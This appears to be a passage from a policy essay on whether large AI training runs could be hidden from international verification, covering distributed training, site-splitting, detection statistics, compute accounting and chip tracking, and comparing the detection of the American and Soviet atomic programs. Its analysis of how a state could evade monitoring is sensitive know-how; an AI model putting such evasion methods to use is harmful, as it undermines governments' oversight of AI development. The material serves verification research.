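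Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical example of the faster connections, a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 American sites joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre-optic cable. The cable would carry 6 million gigabits a second between neighbouring sites, and training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Google has already split training runs between data centers, and Nvidia has tested the approach on a 340-billion-weight model at two sites 1,000 km apart. A secret program that laid new cable would have to dig trenches across several jurisdictions, though a state might already control suitable lines.

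The best-known way to exchange less data between sites is DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps. The sites then combine the changes in their weights into a shared update. In *Import AI 398*, Clark describes a later version that sends the weights in sections, keeps training during the exchange, and rounds the numbers to 4 bits. He points out that a lot of AI policy assumes governments can control AI by watching large data centers, and that distributed training breaks this assumption.

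Companies also have an ordinary reason to want looser connections, since one broken chip can stall a tightly coordinated run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, simulates 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year. In the simulation, a single coordinated cluster does useful work only 40% of the time, even if it can drop its broken parts and continue. Sixteen loosely connected groups reach 86%, because a coordinator combines whatever updates have arrived without waiting for the rest. A secret program that used this method could lose a site without stopping the run.

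Training across distant sites is still less efficient, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges and their combined update is less useful. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. The newer Google method may do better, since its developers found performance comparable to conventional training, but they used thousands of real chips rather than millions. Extra sites also mean more points of failure, more complicated scheduling and more local permits. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses wherever they can get the power, though a state trying to hide its program might still choose many sites.

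### The largest runs so far

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they call the largest collaborative training run over ordinary internet connections. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave. After every 30 steps, participants sent only the 64 largest of each 4,096 weight changes, heavily rounded, which cut the data in each exchange more than 146-fold.

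The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Llama 2 did better on some other tests. It also dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 is proof that the method works rather than a sign that it has reached the frontier. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token:

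6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about a thousandth of Grok 4's training. Google's own test was smaller. The company trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits a second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doesn't expect this by 2030. It thinks the main obstacle is getting enough chips, and is optimistic that bandwidth won't be the limit any time soon. The forecast is therefore reassuring about volunteers and small companies, but much less so about a state that already owns the chips.

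The later stages of training are easier to divide, because separate machines can attempt tasks using a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back the results. The INTELLECT-2 project has done this with more than 800 groups of machines. As developers devote more of their compute to these stages, more of the work could move to scattered sites.

### Thirteen sites of 10 MW

Servers for 100,000 H100s draw 130 MW. Dividing them evenly among 13 sites would put about 7,700 chips and 10 MW of server power at each. A large hospital, a university campus or a cryptocurrency mine might also draw 10 MW around the clock.

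| Sites | Server power at each | H100s at each | Compute needed for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 MW | 100,000 | 1 |
| 13 | 10 MW | 7,700 | 1.65 times as much |
| 130 | 1 MW | 770 | 2.6 times as much |

The last column extends Epoch AI's finding by assuming that each eightfold increase in sites raises the compute needed by 50%. A 100-day run would then take about 165 days at 13 sites, unless the program bought another 65,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart imagine a 20-site version that costs 30% more than a central one, and judge that a state could easily afford it. By Epoch's figures, the penalty would be closer to 80%, which a determined state might still pay.

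Satellite searches might still find a program spread over 13 sites. Each site would need 14–16 MW, including cooling and other equipment, and the searches start to fail only at lower power levels. With 130 sites, each could pass for a hotel or a supermarket, but the program would need far more compute and people to look after all the buildings.

More sites also mean more chances to get caught. If each of 13 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that somebody would find at least one is:

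1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%

Splitting the program therefore helps hide it only if each site is much harder to find than the original single site. It still limits the damage from a discovery, because someone who found one site would see a modest data center and might not suspect that 12 more existed.

The sites also have to communicate over outside lines, while exchanges between chips in a single data center stay inside it. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious transfers between sites, though it warns that a competent adversary might defeat this. Providers would be little help against a program run by their own government. The paper's other suggestions include limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters and having intelligence agencies look for distributed runs.

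### Searching among ordinary data centers

The usual count of data centers comes from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low, because the study missed some companies' private data centers and some Chinese sites. The study is also old, and SynMax expected about 200 American projects, averaging 50 MW, to open in 2026 alone. Neither range includes the hospitals, smelters and warehouses that an investigator might confuse with a data center.

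Suppose there are 1,000 candidate sites and one of them houses a secret program. A test flags 90% of secret programs, but also flags 5% of innocent sites. These figures are invented, but they would be good for a search by satellite. On average, the test produces 0.9 correct flags and about 50 false ones:

Chance that a flagged site is the real one = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%

A government that accused the owner of a flagged site would almost certainly be wrong. The test is still useful, because it cuts the list from 1,000 sites to about 51. A second test with the same accuracy would raise the chance that a flagged site is the real one to about 25%, and a third would raise it to 85%, but only if the tests made their mistakes independently. With three tests, the investigators would also have a 27% chance of missing the real site at some stage.

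If the test worked equally well on small sites, a program split among 13 of the 1,000 sites would be easier to find by this method, and about 19% of the flags would be correct. But many more sites look like a small site than like a large one. With 20,000 candidates, the same test would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of the flags would be correct.

Better information at the start helps more than a slightly better test. If an informant narrowed the list to 20 sites, one of them secret, a flag from the original test would be right almost half the time. Nuclear inspectors came to depend on such information. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an inspection system that was designed around declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments then strengthened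 the system, partly by making it easier to inspect suspicious sites. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest version, though an undetected program would not appear in that record.

### Secret work at a known address

A developer can hide a secret AI program in part of a known data center, where the cooling fans, substation, guards and chip deliveries already have a public explanation. That explanation can be true but incomplete. To hide the program, the developer may only need to control who can see a list of computing jobs, whereas hiding a whole building would mean suppressing or disguising all of those signs for years.

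About a tenth of the computing capacity at OpenAI's Abilene site could repeat Grok 4's training in three months. A data center's power use varies anyway, so even somebody reading the site's electricity meter would find it hard to detect a project of that size. Nothing suggests that OpenAI is hiding such a project there, but an outsider couldn't rule one out without access to the computers or help from somebody who had it.

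Governments already buy secret computing from companies whose names are public. In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents chips to the biggest AI developers, announced that it would run its AI cloud inside facilities accredited for classified work. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the customers are US intelligence and defence agencies and the contractor Leidos will handle accreditation and security. The public knows that the service exists, who supplies it and roughly who will use it. The agencies may only want to run existing models on secret documents. If one of them trained a new model there instead, the building would look the same, and only people with security clearances would know.

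Inspectors with access could do much better. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, partly by rerunning some of the jobs, and work out whether enough chip time is left over for a forbidden training run. At a large site, the check has to be very thorough. If inspectors at Abilene couldn't account for 5% of its capacity over three months, the missing chip time would be enough for about half of Grok 4's training.

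Scher and Thiergart also suggest physically limiting how much data can enter or leave small groups of chips, perhaps 128 at a time. Each group could still answer customers' questions in text, but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This would be simpler than reading the operator's code, although better methods of distributed training would make the limit less effective by reducing how much data chips need to exchange. Scher and Thiergart also recommend keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities, because states would resist inspections of their classified computers.

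### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for the buildings that house them. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, which would draw about 6 MW. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips. Searching for buildings would also waste effort, since more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to non-AI work, according to a 2024 figure they cite. AI's share has probably grown since, but many data centers still have no AI chips to inspect.

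Chip tracking is especially useful against a program spread over many sites. Thirteen small sites together need at least as many chips as one large site, and perhaps 65% more. If the records show where every chip went, they reveal the sites even when the buildings are inconspicuous.

Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking new chips is feasible, but it comes too late for chips already sold. They cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Governments would still have to search for those, which would be enough for ten programs of 100,000 chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider hidden sites the part of verification most likely to fail as training comes to need less compute. If tracking of new chips then worked perfectly, governments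 would need to search for the missing ones only once, at the start of an agreement.

Scher and Thiergart also want governments to monitor data center construction. They think this might be enough for a government regulating its own companies, but they trust chip records more for monitoring another state. Neither method would expose secret work in a known data center, because the building and its chips would already be registered.

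## What outsiders saw of the American and Soviet atomic programs

The United States and the Soviet Union both developed atomic bombs in secret in the 1940s, and both needed enormous factories to do it. Many of the records are now open, so historians can compare what outsiders believed at the time with what was happening.

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest takes huge plants and a great deal of electricity. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so engineers make it in nuclear reactors. Either way, producing the material takes more effort than designing the bomb.

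### The size of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, had three main sites. Workers separated uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, while scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. The army bought about 60,000 acres of farmland for Oak Ridge in 1942, according to the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*. Bill Wilcox, a chemist who worked at Oak Ridge, said in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project that Hanford covered 500,000 acres.

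*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts spending through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, or about $30 billion in 2012 money. Oak Ridge took 63% of it, Hanford 21% and Los Alamos only 4%. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* divides the total by the four bombs built and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. That average is a little misleading because nearly three-quarters of the money went on plant and other start-up costs, and the plants could keep producing material for more bombs.

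The contractors' workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses a once-secret personnel report to estimate that about 485,000 people worked on the wartime bombs in total, though the hiring records may count some of them twice. In an average month, 20% of Hanford's construction workers and 17% of Oak Ridge's left. Thousands of people therefore went home every month and could describe what they had seen.

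Most Manhattan Project workers had little to tell. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* notes that only project officials and top scientists knew the aim. When Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be working on, the interviewer said only that it was secret. In the simple leak model, therefore, only a small fraction of the workforce could have revealed the project's purpose.

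The project also needed scarce materials. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge separated uranium with giant electromagnets, which would normally have had copper windings. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled in his memoir that defence projects wanted far more copper than the country had (quoted in Isegoria, *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded*, 2025). The army borrowed thousands of tons of silver from the US Treasury instead, so another government department knew the army wanted an extraordinary amount of metal for something.

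### Did Oak Ridge use a seventh of America's electricity?

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, wrote in his autobiography that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, repeats the claim, as does a sign described in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*.

The figure is wrong by a factor of about 16. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed checked it against production records. Oak Ridge's heaviest sustained use during the war was about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, or about 0.9 percent of the 22.7 billion the whole country generated in an average month.

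Average power = 200 million kWh ÷ 744 hours ≈ 269 MW

Share of US generation = 200 million ÷ 22.7 billion ≈ 0.9%

A seventh of national generation would have averaged nearly 4,400 MW. Oak Ridge's transmission equipment could deliver only 310 MW, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplied it, had a total capacity of 2,507 MW. Reed guesses that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of the utility's capacity, which was about an eighth.

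Even the correct figure is large for one customer and would have stood out in the utility's records, though those records would not have shown what Oak Ridge was making.

### Neighbours, Congress and the press

The project was obvious to the people who already lived at Oak Ridge. According to the Tennessee Encyclopedia, the government told them to leave in the autumn of 1942, sometimes with only a notice nailed to a fence post. Within a year they had all gone. Roane County lost about an eighth of its land and Anderson County a seventh. Some owners disputed the price in court, so the land purchase also left a record of lawsuits.

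A city, Oak Ridge, then went up on the farmland. The first plans were for 13,000 residents, but by 1945 it had 75,000, according to the Nuclear Museum, and was the fifth largest city in Tennessee. Everyone nearby knew that the government was doing something very big behind the fence.

Few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the bomb might cost $400 million, but it cost five times as much. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* describes how officials briefed a small group of politicians so that they would approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet. In 1943, a committee led by Harry Truman, then a senator, that investigated waste in war spending started asking about Hanford. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to stop, and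 he agreed. Truman had found a suspicious amount of spending but did not learn the details of the bomb until he became president in April 1945.

Newspapers mostly printed nothing about atomic energy because the government's Office of Censorship had asked them not to. But in March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a column by John Raper about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico run by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Raper had the place and the director right, but he had only local rumours about its purpose, including poison gas and explosives.

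### Why Germany missed it

Germany had excellent physicists and good reason to look for an American bomb, but its leading scientists seem to have had no idea how far the Americans had got. When the news of Hiroshima came, Britain was holding ten German nuclear scientists in a country house fitted with hidden microphones. Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic. German agents may still have reported on the project, but any such report had not convinced the people best qualified to interpret it.

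Part of the explanation may be that the German scientists judged the problem by their own progress. Sources disagree about how much they had made. Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a declassified CIA article, says they were just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction when the war ended. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes Heisenberg as "on the verge of building a bomb".

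Wellerstein is surely right that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, because it never moved from laboratory work to industrial production. The Americans achieved their first chain reaction in December 1942 and still needed two and a half years and most of their $1.89 billion to produce a bomb. Heisenberg had seen nothing on that scale in Germany, so he may have found it hard to imagine the Americans doing it in Tennessee.

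### What Soviet spies learned

The Soviet Union was an American ally during the war and understood far more. *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), by the historian David Holloway, describes how the young physicist Georgii Flerov looked through foreign journals in a library in 1942 and found that the leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Flerov correctly concluded from the missing papers alone that their work had become secret, and he wrote to Stalin. Soviet agents in Britain had already reported on atomic research there.

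Spies then supplied information that was not available in libraries. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb. Soviet officials worried that information from one source might be an American trick, so having a second source mattered. Other agents passed on plans of an Oak Ridge plant and tiny samples of uranium-235. In all, Soviet intelligence received about 10,000 pages of technical material. Most of the spies acted out of political conviction, which vetting for debts or drunkenness would not have revealed.

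The American government also gave some of its secrets away when it published the Smyth Report, a detailed account of the project, five days after bombing Hiroshima. Groves supported publication because the report left out the most technical details and would show former staff what they could talk about. His critics objected that even the general outline would save a rival time. In his history *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong, because Soviet engineers could use the report to see which methods worked.

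Burr (2009), an analyst at the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet workers still had to mine the uranium and build the factories.

Hundreds of thousands of people saw the Manhattan Project's sites. The government hid the sites' purpose from most of those people, from most of Congress and apparently from Germany's best physicists, but Stalin's officials learned it years before Truman did.

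### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union set out to hide the sites as well. It began building its first nuclear cities in 1946–47, in dense forest deep inside the country, partly to protect them from bombing. *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists ten such cities, none of which appeared on maps. Sarov, where scientists designed the weapons, was called Arzamas-16.

These places still needed many workers. Wellerstein has seen estimates of about 600,000 for the whole Soviet effort, close to the American total. Some came from the Gulag, the Soviet system of prison camps, according to Dagger and Cloak's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945-70* (2007), which reposts the CIA article. Unlike workers at Hanford, prisoners could not resign and move to another state. Even so, some people who had seen the sites eventually talked. The National Security Archive has a CIA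 report from someone who had helped build a plutonium plant in the closed city of Krasnoyarsk-26.

Soviet uranium was easier to follow because much of it came from occupied or allied countries. A State Department note of July 1949 put the supply at 570–850 tons of uranium oxide a year. More than 80% came from abroad, mainly from Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, and from Czechoslovakia.

The Soviet Union also took German scientists, and Steury describes how Western intelligence tracked them. Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the Nazis, left Germany with six colleagues in 1945. In 1946 another physicist, Adolf Krebs, went to the Soviet Union for a job interview with Riehl at Elektrostal, a new complex 40 miles east of Moscow. The Soviet authorities let Krebs return to Germany, where he crossed to the West and reported that Riehl's team was producing uranium at Elektrostal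 on an industrial scale. Soviet censors removed a great deal from the scientists' letters home, but the letters still helped confirm who was working together because Riehl's colleagues all used the same Moscow post office box.

The best evidence came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, south of Berlin. An engineer there reported in December 1946 that it had begun making distilled metallic calcium. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while all the factories in the United States together made only 3–5 tons a year. Very pure calcium is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and analysts could think of no non-nuclear use for so much of it. That summer, an informant provided shipping papers for three railway wagons of calcium going to Elektrostal, so American intelligence also knew where some of the calcium was going.

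### The estimate of July 1949

American analysts calculated that this much calcium could support the production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But they trusted a separate estimate, based on prewar geological surveys, that the Soviet Union had far too little uranium for production on that scale.

A June 1947 report acknowledged that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors, but said that the known uranium could not sustain them. It concluded that the Soviet program was going badly and had at most a small experimental reactor. It estimated that if the program progressed from there as fast as the American one had, the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before January 1950. But Soviet miners were already working uranium deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

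| Date of estimate | Earliest possible bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | "Almost certain" not before 1951 | Doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| Actual test | 29 August 1949 | |

As Steury remarks, the estimates became more precise and less accurate. The July 1948 memo to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, described a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 as only "remotely possible". It also passed on a report that the lack of progress had disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947. The report may have been true, but a dictator's impatience is weak evidence that the program was slow.

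The July 1949 version was the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949). According to the State Department's covering note, it was the first to rest on reliable intelligence instead of educated guesses. The committee had definite proof of a large Soviet effort to make heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, and signs of a plant for extracting plutonium. It had not heard even a rumour of suitable graphite, which also slows neutrons, but it did not rule out a graphite reactor. A Soviet graphite reactor had been making plutonium since 1948.

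The note also predicted that the mines in Saxony would be exhausted in about a year. Uranium mining there continued until 1990.

Steury offers several reasons for the mistake. Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers, who may have been more comfortable with geological data than with an informant's shipping papers. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem at the time, blamed hubris. The CIA office responsible for the estimates was also busy with the Berlin blockade and devoted none of its roughly 80 major estimates between 1946 and 1949 to the Soviet bomb. All three explanations seem plausible. In each, the evidence had already been collected, so more spies or better photographs might have made little difference.

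Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a later RAND study, based largely on non-secret sources, which found that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as America's. Many officials had assumed that it started only after the war.

After the Soviet test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency's forecast had been wrong by only "a few months". The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) likewise compares the test with the forecast's earliest date, mid-1950, which was about ten months too late. The committee's chairman read out the date the CIA had called most probable, mid-1953, which was almost four years too late.

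### Finding the test from the air

American intelligence did much better at detecting the explosion itself. An explosion above ground throws radioactive debris into the air, and the wind carries it across borders. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, assigned the air force to watch for foreign tests. A temporary network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, a few months before the first Soviet test that August.

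On 3 September, five days after the test, a weather plane carrying special filters flew from Japan to Alaska. Technicians there checked the filters with a Geiger counter and found radioactivity. This was the network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The air force therefore sent more planes to collect samples. Britain had no routine flight planned until 14 September, so it sent special ones to meet the same air mass north of Scotland. The US Navy had been quietly collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington, D.C., since April, and the rainwater also contained debris.

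According to Burr, scientists then ruled out other explanations. The contractor Tracerlab and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed samples separately and agreed that they contained recent fission products. Meteorologists traced the air back to its origin. The air force's atomic detection office concluded that the bomb had used plutonium and had exploded between 27 and 30 August.

On 9 September, Hillenkoetter gave Truman a cautious first report of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific. His first suggested cause was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). The concentrations were higher than any since the American tests at Enewetak in the Pacific, according to Foreign Policy. Yet on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test, CIA analysts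 issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb, because of either secrecy inside the government or simple disorganisation.

Soviet leaders had hoped to keep their first atomic test quiet so that the Americans would not speed up their own program. They had not known that anyone could detect it, and learned from spies at the British Embassy how it had been detected. The detection showed Truman that the American monopoly was over, but it came too late for him to act before the Soviet Union had a working bomb.

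### The photograph of a control room

By the late 1950s the CIA knew where several Soviet atomic plants were and wanted to know how much they could produce. The output of a uranium separation plant is proportional to the electricity it uses, so the agency tried to estimate the power supply. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt describes how his colleague Charles Reeves did this for three sites in the Urals: a plutonium plant at Kyshtym, a uranium separation plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, and a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose the CIA did not know.

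Everything about electricity in the Urals was officially secret. But in August 1958, Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph in *Ogonyok*, a popular Soviet magazine, of the control room in Sverdlovsk from which engineers ran the regional grid. A huge diagram on the wall showed power stations, substations and the lines between them. Reeves, who had once run the grid around Boston from a similar room, joked that the answer was there in front of them.

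The censor had taped over the names and meters, and the edges of the diagram were missing. Reeves knew of nobody in America or Britain who could read the symbols, but Lowenhaupt kept pestering him to try.

Reeves first identified the Kama hydroelectric station, which had 24 small generators. A very long panel in one corner had to represent it, because the panel's transmission lines were connected in the same pattern as in a diagram he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. The Soviet press had reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation near Sverdlovsk. He followed those lines across the wall and could then identify other stations further along the network.

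Reeves then tested his reading of the symbols. British engineers had visited two of the region's power stations in 1957 and counted eight generators at one and five at the other. The panels he had matched to these stations had eight and five dots in the right places. The dots were therefore generators, so he could count the generators at stations no Westerner had visited.

The rest took months of checking. Lowenhaupt lists 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returning prisoners of war, 4 accounts by visiting delegations and about 25 photographs taken on the ground. Cameras on unmanned balloons had photographed the straight gaps cut through forests for power lines. Reeves also found another print of the *Ogonyok* picture, cropped slightly higher, which showed part of a substation at the uranium plant.

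Reeves traced one missing power line using a Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals. The book mentioned a 220-kilovolt line running 102 miles from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, well short of the city. The author had apparently named Sverdlovsk to avoid mentioning the secret plant, but had given the line's true length.

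By April 1959 Reeves had worked out that ten high-voltage lines supplied Verkh-Neyvinsk. He calculated how much power they would carry, given the output of the power stations feeding them.

| Site | Estimated power | What later photographs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW, give or take 15% | Estimate about 10% too high |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW, give or take 30% | Hidden by cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | Layout of substations as expected |

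An American U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites in July 1959, providing a check on the estimates. If the estimate for Verkh-Neyvinsk was 10% too high, the real figure was about 910 MW, well within Reeves's range. Lowenhaupt was writing about a friend's success in the agency's own journal, so he had good reason to pick a case that went well, but Reeves had committed to a figure before the flight.

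Other CIA analysts were estimating all the electricity generated in the region and subtracting what ordinary industry and homes used. With that method, as with chip accounting, a small error in the total could be larger than the answer, a problem Reeves's method also avoided. *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a later CIA study that used satellite pictures, put the region's capacity at about 6,500 MW. A 5% error in that figure would be 325 MW, more than Reeves's estimates for Kyshtym and Nizhnyaya Tura combined.

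Reeves's work was impressive but slow. Almost ten years after the first Soviet test, Reeves took about eight months to produce figures for three sites whose locations the CIA already knew. The work also required a grid engineer who could read Russian, and it depended on the Soviet Union publishing a surprising amount about its power stations. A stricter censor could have kept the picture out of the magazine, but to prevent the estimates he would also have had to catch the trade journals and the anniversary book.

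*Mission to Birch Woods*, another CIA article, says that specialists could need months to interpret even the better U-2 photographs of an atomic plant, because Soviet engineers had designed their own plants instead of copying American ones. Reeves had correctly worked out the substations at Nizhnyaya Tura and put an upper limit on the site's power, but he could not tell from either what the site was for. It turned out to be where the Soviet Union made and stored nuclear weapons.

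## The atomic programs and frontier AI compared in scale

The uranium plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk used about 910 MW in 1959. The largest AI data center on Epoch AI's public list, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power. A single AI site can therefore use as much power as one of the biggest plants in the Soviet atomic program. Comparing whole programs is harder, because "frontier AI" can mean a building, a company or an industry, and because 1940s money has no single modern equivalent.

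### Converting the money

The Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion, which the Veterans Breakfast Club puts at $30–50 billion in today's prices, depending on the method. OpenAI's site at Abilene will cost about as much. But the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s, so the bomb took a larger share of the country's output. Epoch AI puts the project's peak annual cost at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion today.

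The project's spending peaked in 1944 at $939 million, according to figures from the official history *The New World* that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article. As a share of the economy, a dollar spent in 1944 is equivalent to about $130 now, and the whole wartime project to about $245 billion. Share of the economy is a better measure for studying secrecy, because suppliers and neighbours are more likely to notice a program that takes a large part of the country's copper, power or labour.

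The table gives both measures. Its US percentages for AI assume a GDP of $30.5 trillion, the figure Epoch's conversion implies. The economy has grown since, so the percentages are slightly too high. An asterisk marks an estimate or a figure calculated from one.

| | Manhattan Project | Soviet program | One data center (Abilene) | One company (Anthropic) | AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.89 billion to end of 1945; $30–50 billion at today's prices* | No meaningful dollar figure | $32 billion when complete* | $17.6 billion in third quarter of 2026* | $720–740 billion in 2026, four companies* |
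| Yearly share of economy | 0.4% of US GDP at peak* | Unknown | 0.05% of US GDP* | 0.23% of US GDP* | 2.4% of US GDP, or 0.6% of world GDP* |
| Average electricity use | 269 MW at Oak Ridge, August 1945 | 910 MW at one plant, 1959* | 640–860 MW* | 1.1–1.4 GW at two sites* | 26–35 GW* |
| Share of supply | 0.9% of US | Unknown | 0.13–0.17% of US* | 0.2–0.3% of US* | 0.7–1% of world* |
| Workforce | 125,310 at peak; 485,000 in total* | 600,000 in total* | A few thousand builders* | 5,300 employees | No reliable count |
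| Land and sites | About 560,000 acres at Oak Ridge and Hanford | Ten closed cities | 875 acres | Mostly other companies' sites | 96 large sites on Epoch's list |
| Special materials | Uranium, plutonium, thousands of tons of silver | 570–850 tons of uranium oxide a year* | 1.02 million H100e* | 1.09 million H100e at two sites* | Over 20 million H100e at end of 2025* |
| Start to first result | 3 years, to July 1945 | 4 years, from August 1945 | 15 months to first 200 MW | 2 years to first public model | No single start or result |

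The Soviet column has no cost because official rouble prices and prison labour don't convert into a meaningful number of dollars.

The AI power figures are based on installed capacity, with 30% added to IT power for cooling and other equipment, the average across Epoch's list. Sites are assumed to use 60–80% of their capacity. The industry figure is also scaled up from the 45% of AI compute that Epoch has located. Because that 45% is uncertain, the true total could be anywhere from about 15 to 52 GW. The shares of electricity generation are based on assumed averages of about 500 GW in the United States and 3,500 GW worldwide.

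On the central estimate, AI uses about the same share of the world's electricity as Oak Ridge used of America's. AI's share of US electricity must be higher, because most of the large sites on the list are in the United States.

AI data centers need far less land than the atomic programs did, so a government hiding one would have to evict far fewer farmers. Abilene uses two to three times as much power as wartime Oak Ridge did, on less than a sixtieth of the area. If all 96 sites on Epoch's list were as large as Abilene, they would cover 84,000 acres, about a sixth of Hanford.

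### What the company and industry figures count

The Anthropic column uses figures the company disclosed as it prepared to go public. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $17 billion and its operating loss as $567 million, which puts its costs at about $17.6 billion, or about $70 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

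OpenAI is even bigger by this measure. PYMNTS reports revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, which implies costs of about $21 billion. Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the *Financial Times* puts the loss at $13.5 billion. OpenAI spent $34 billion in all of 2025, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). The $45 billion in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) is a poor guide to the company's size, because cash burn leaves out spending that revenue covers.

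Anthropic's running costs come to about $13 million a year per employee. The Manhattan Project spent the equivalent of about $1 million per worker in 1944, measured by share of the economy. The comparison overstates the difference, because the Manhattan figure includes construction workers while Anthropic's leaves out the people who make its chips and run its data centers. Leaving them out also matters for secrecy, because an AI developer can buy or rent what other people produce without telling them what it is for. A very expensive program may therefore need only a few thousand people of its own.

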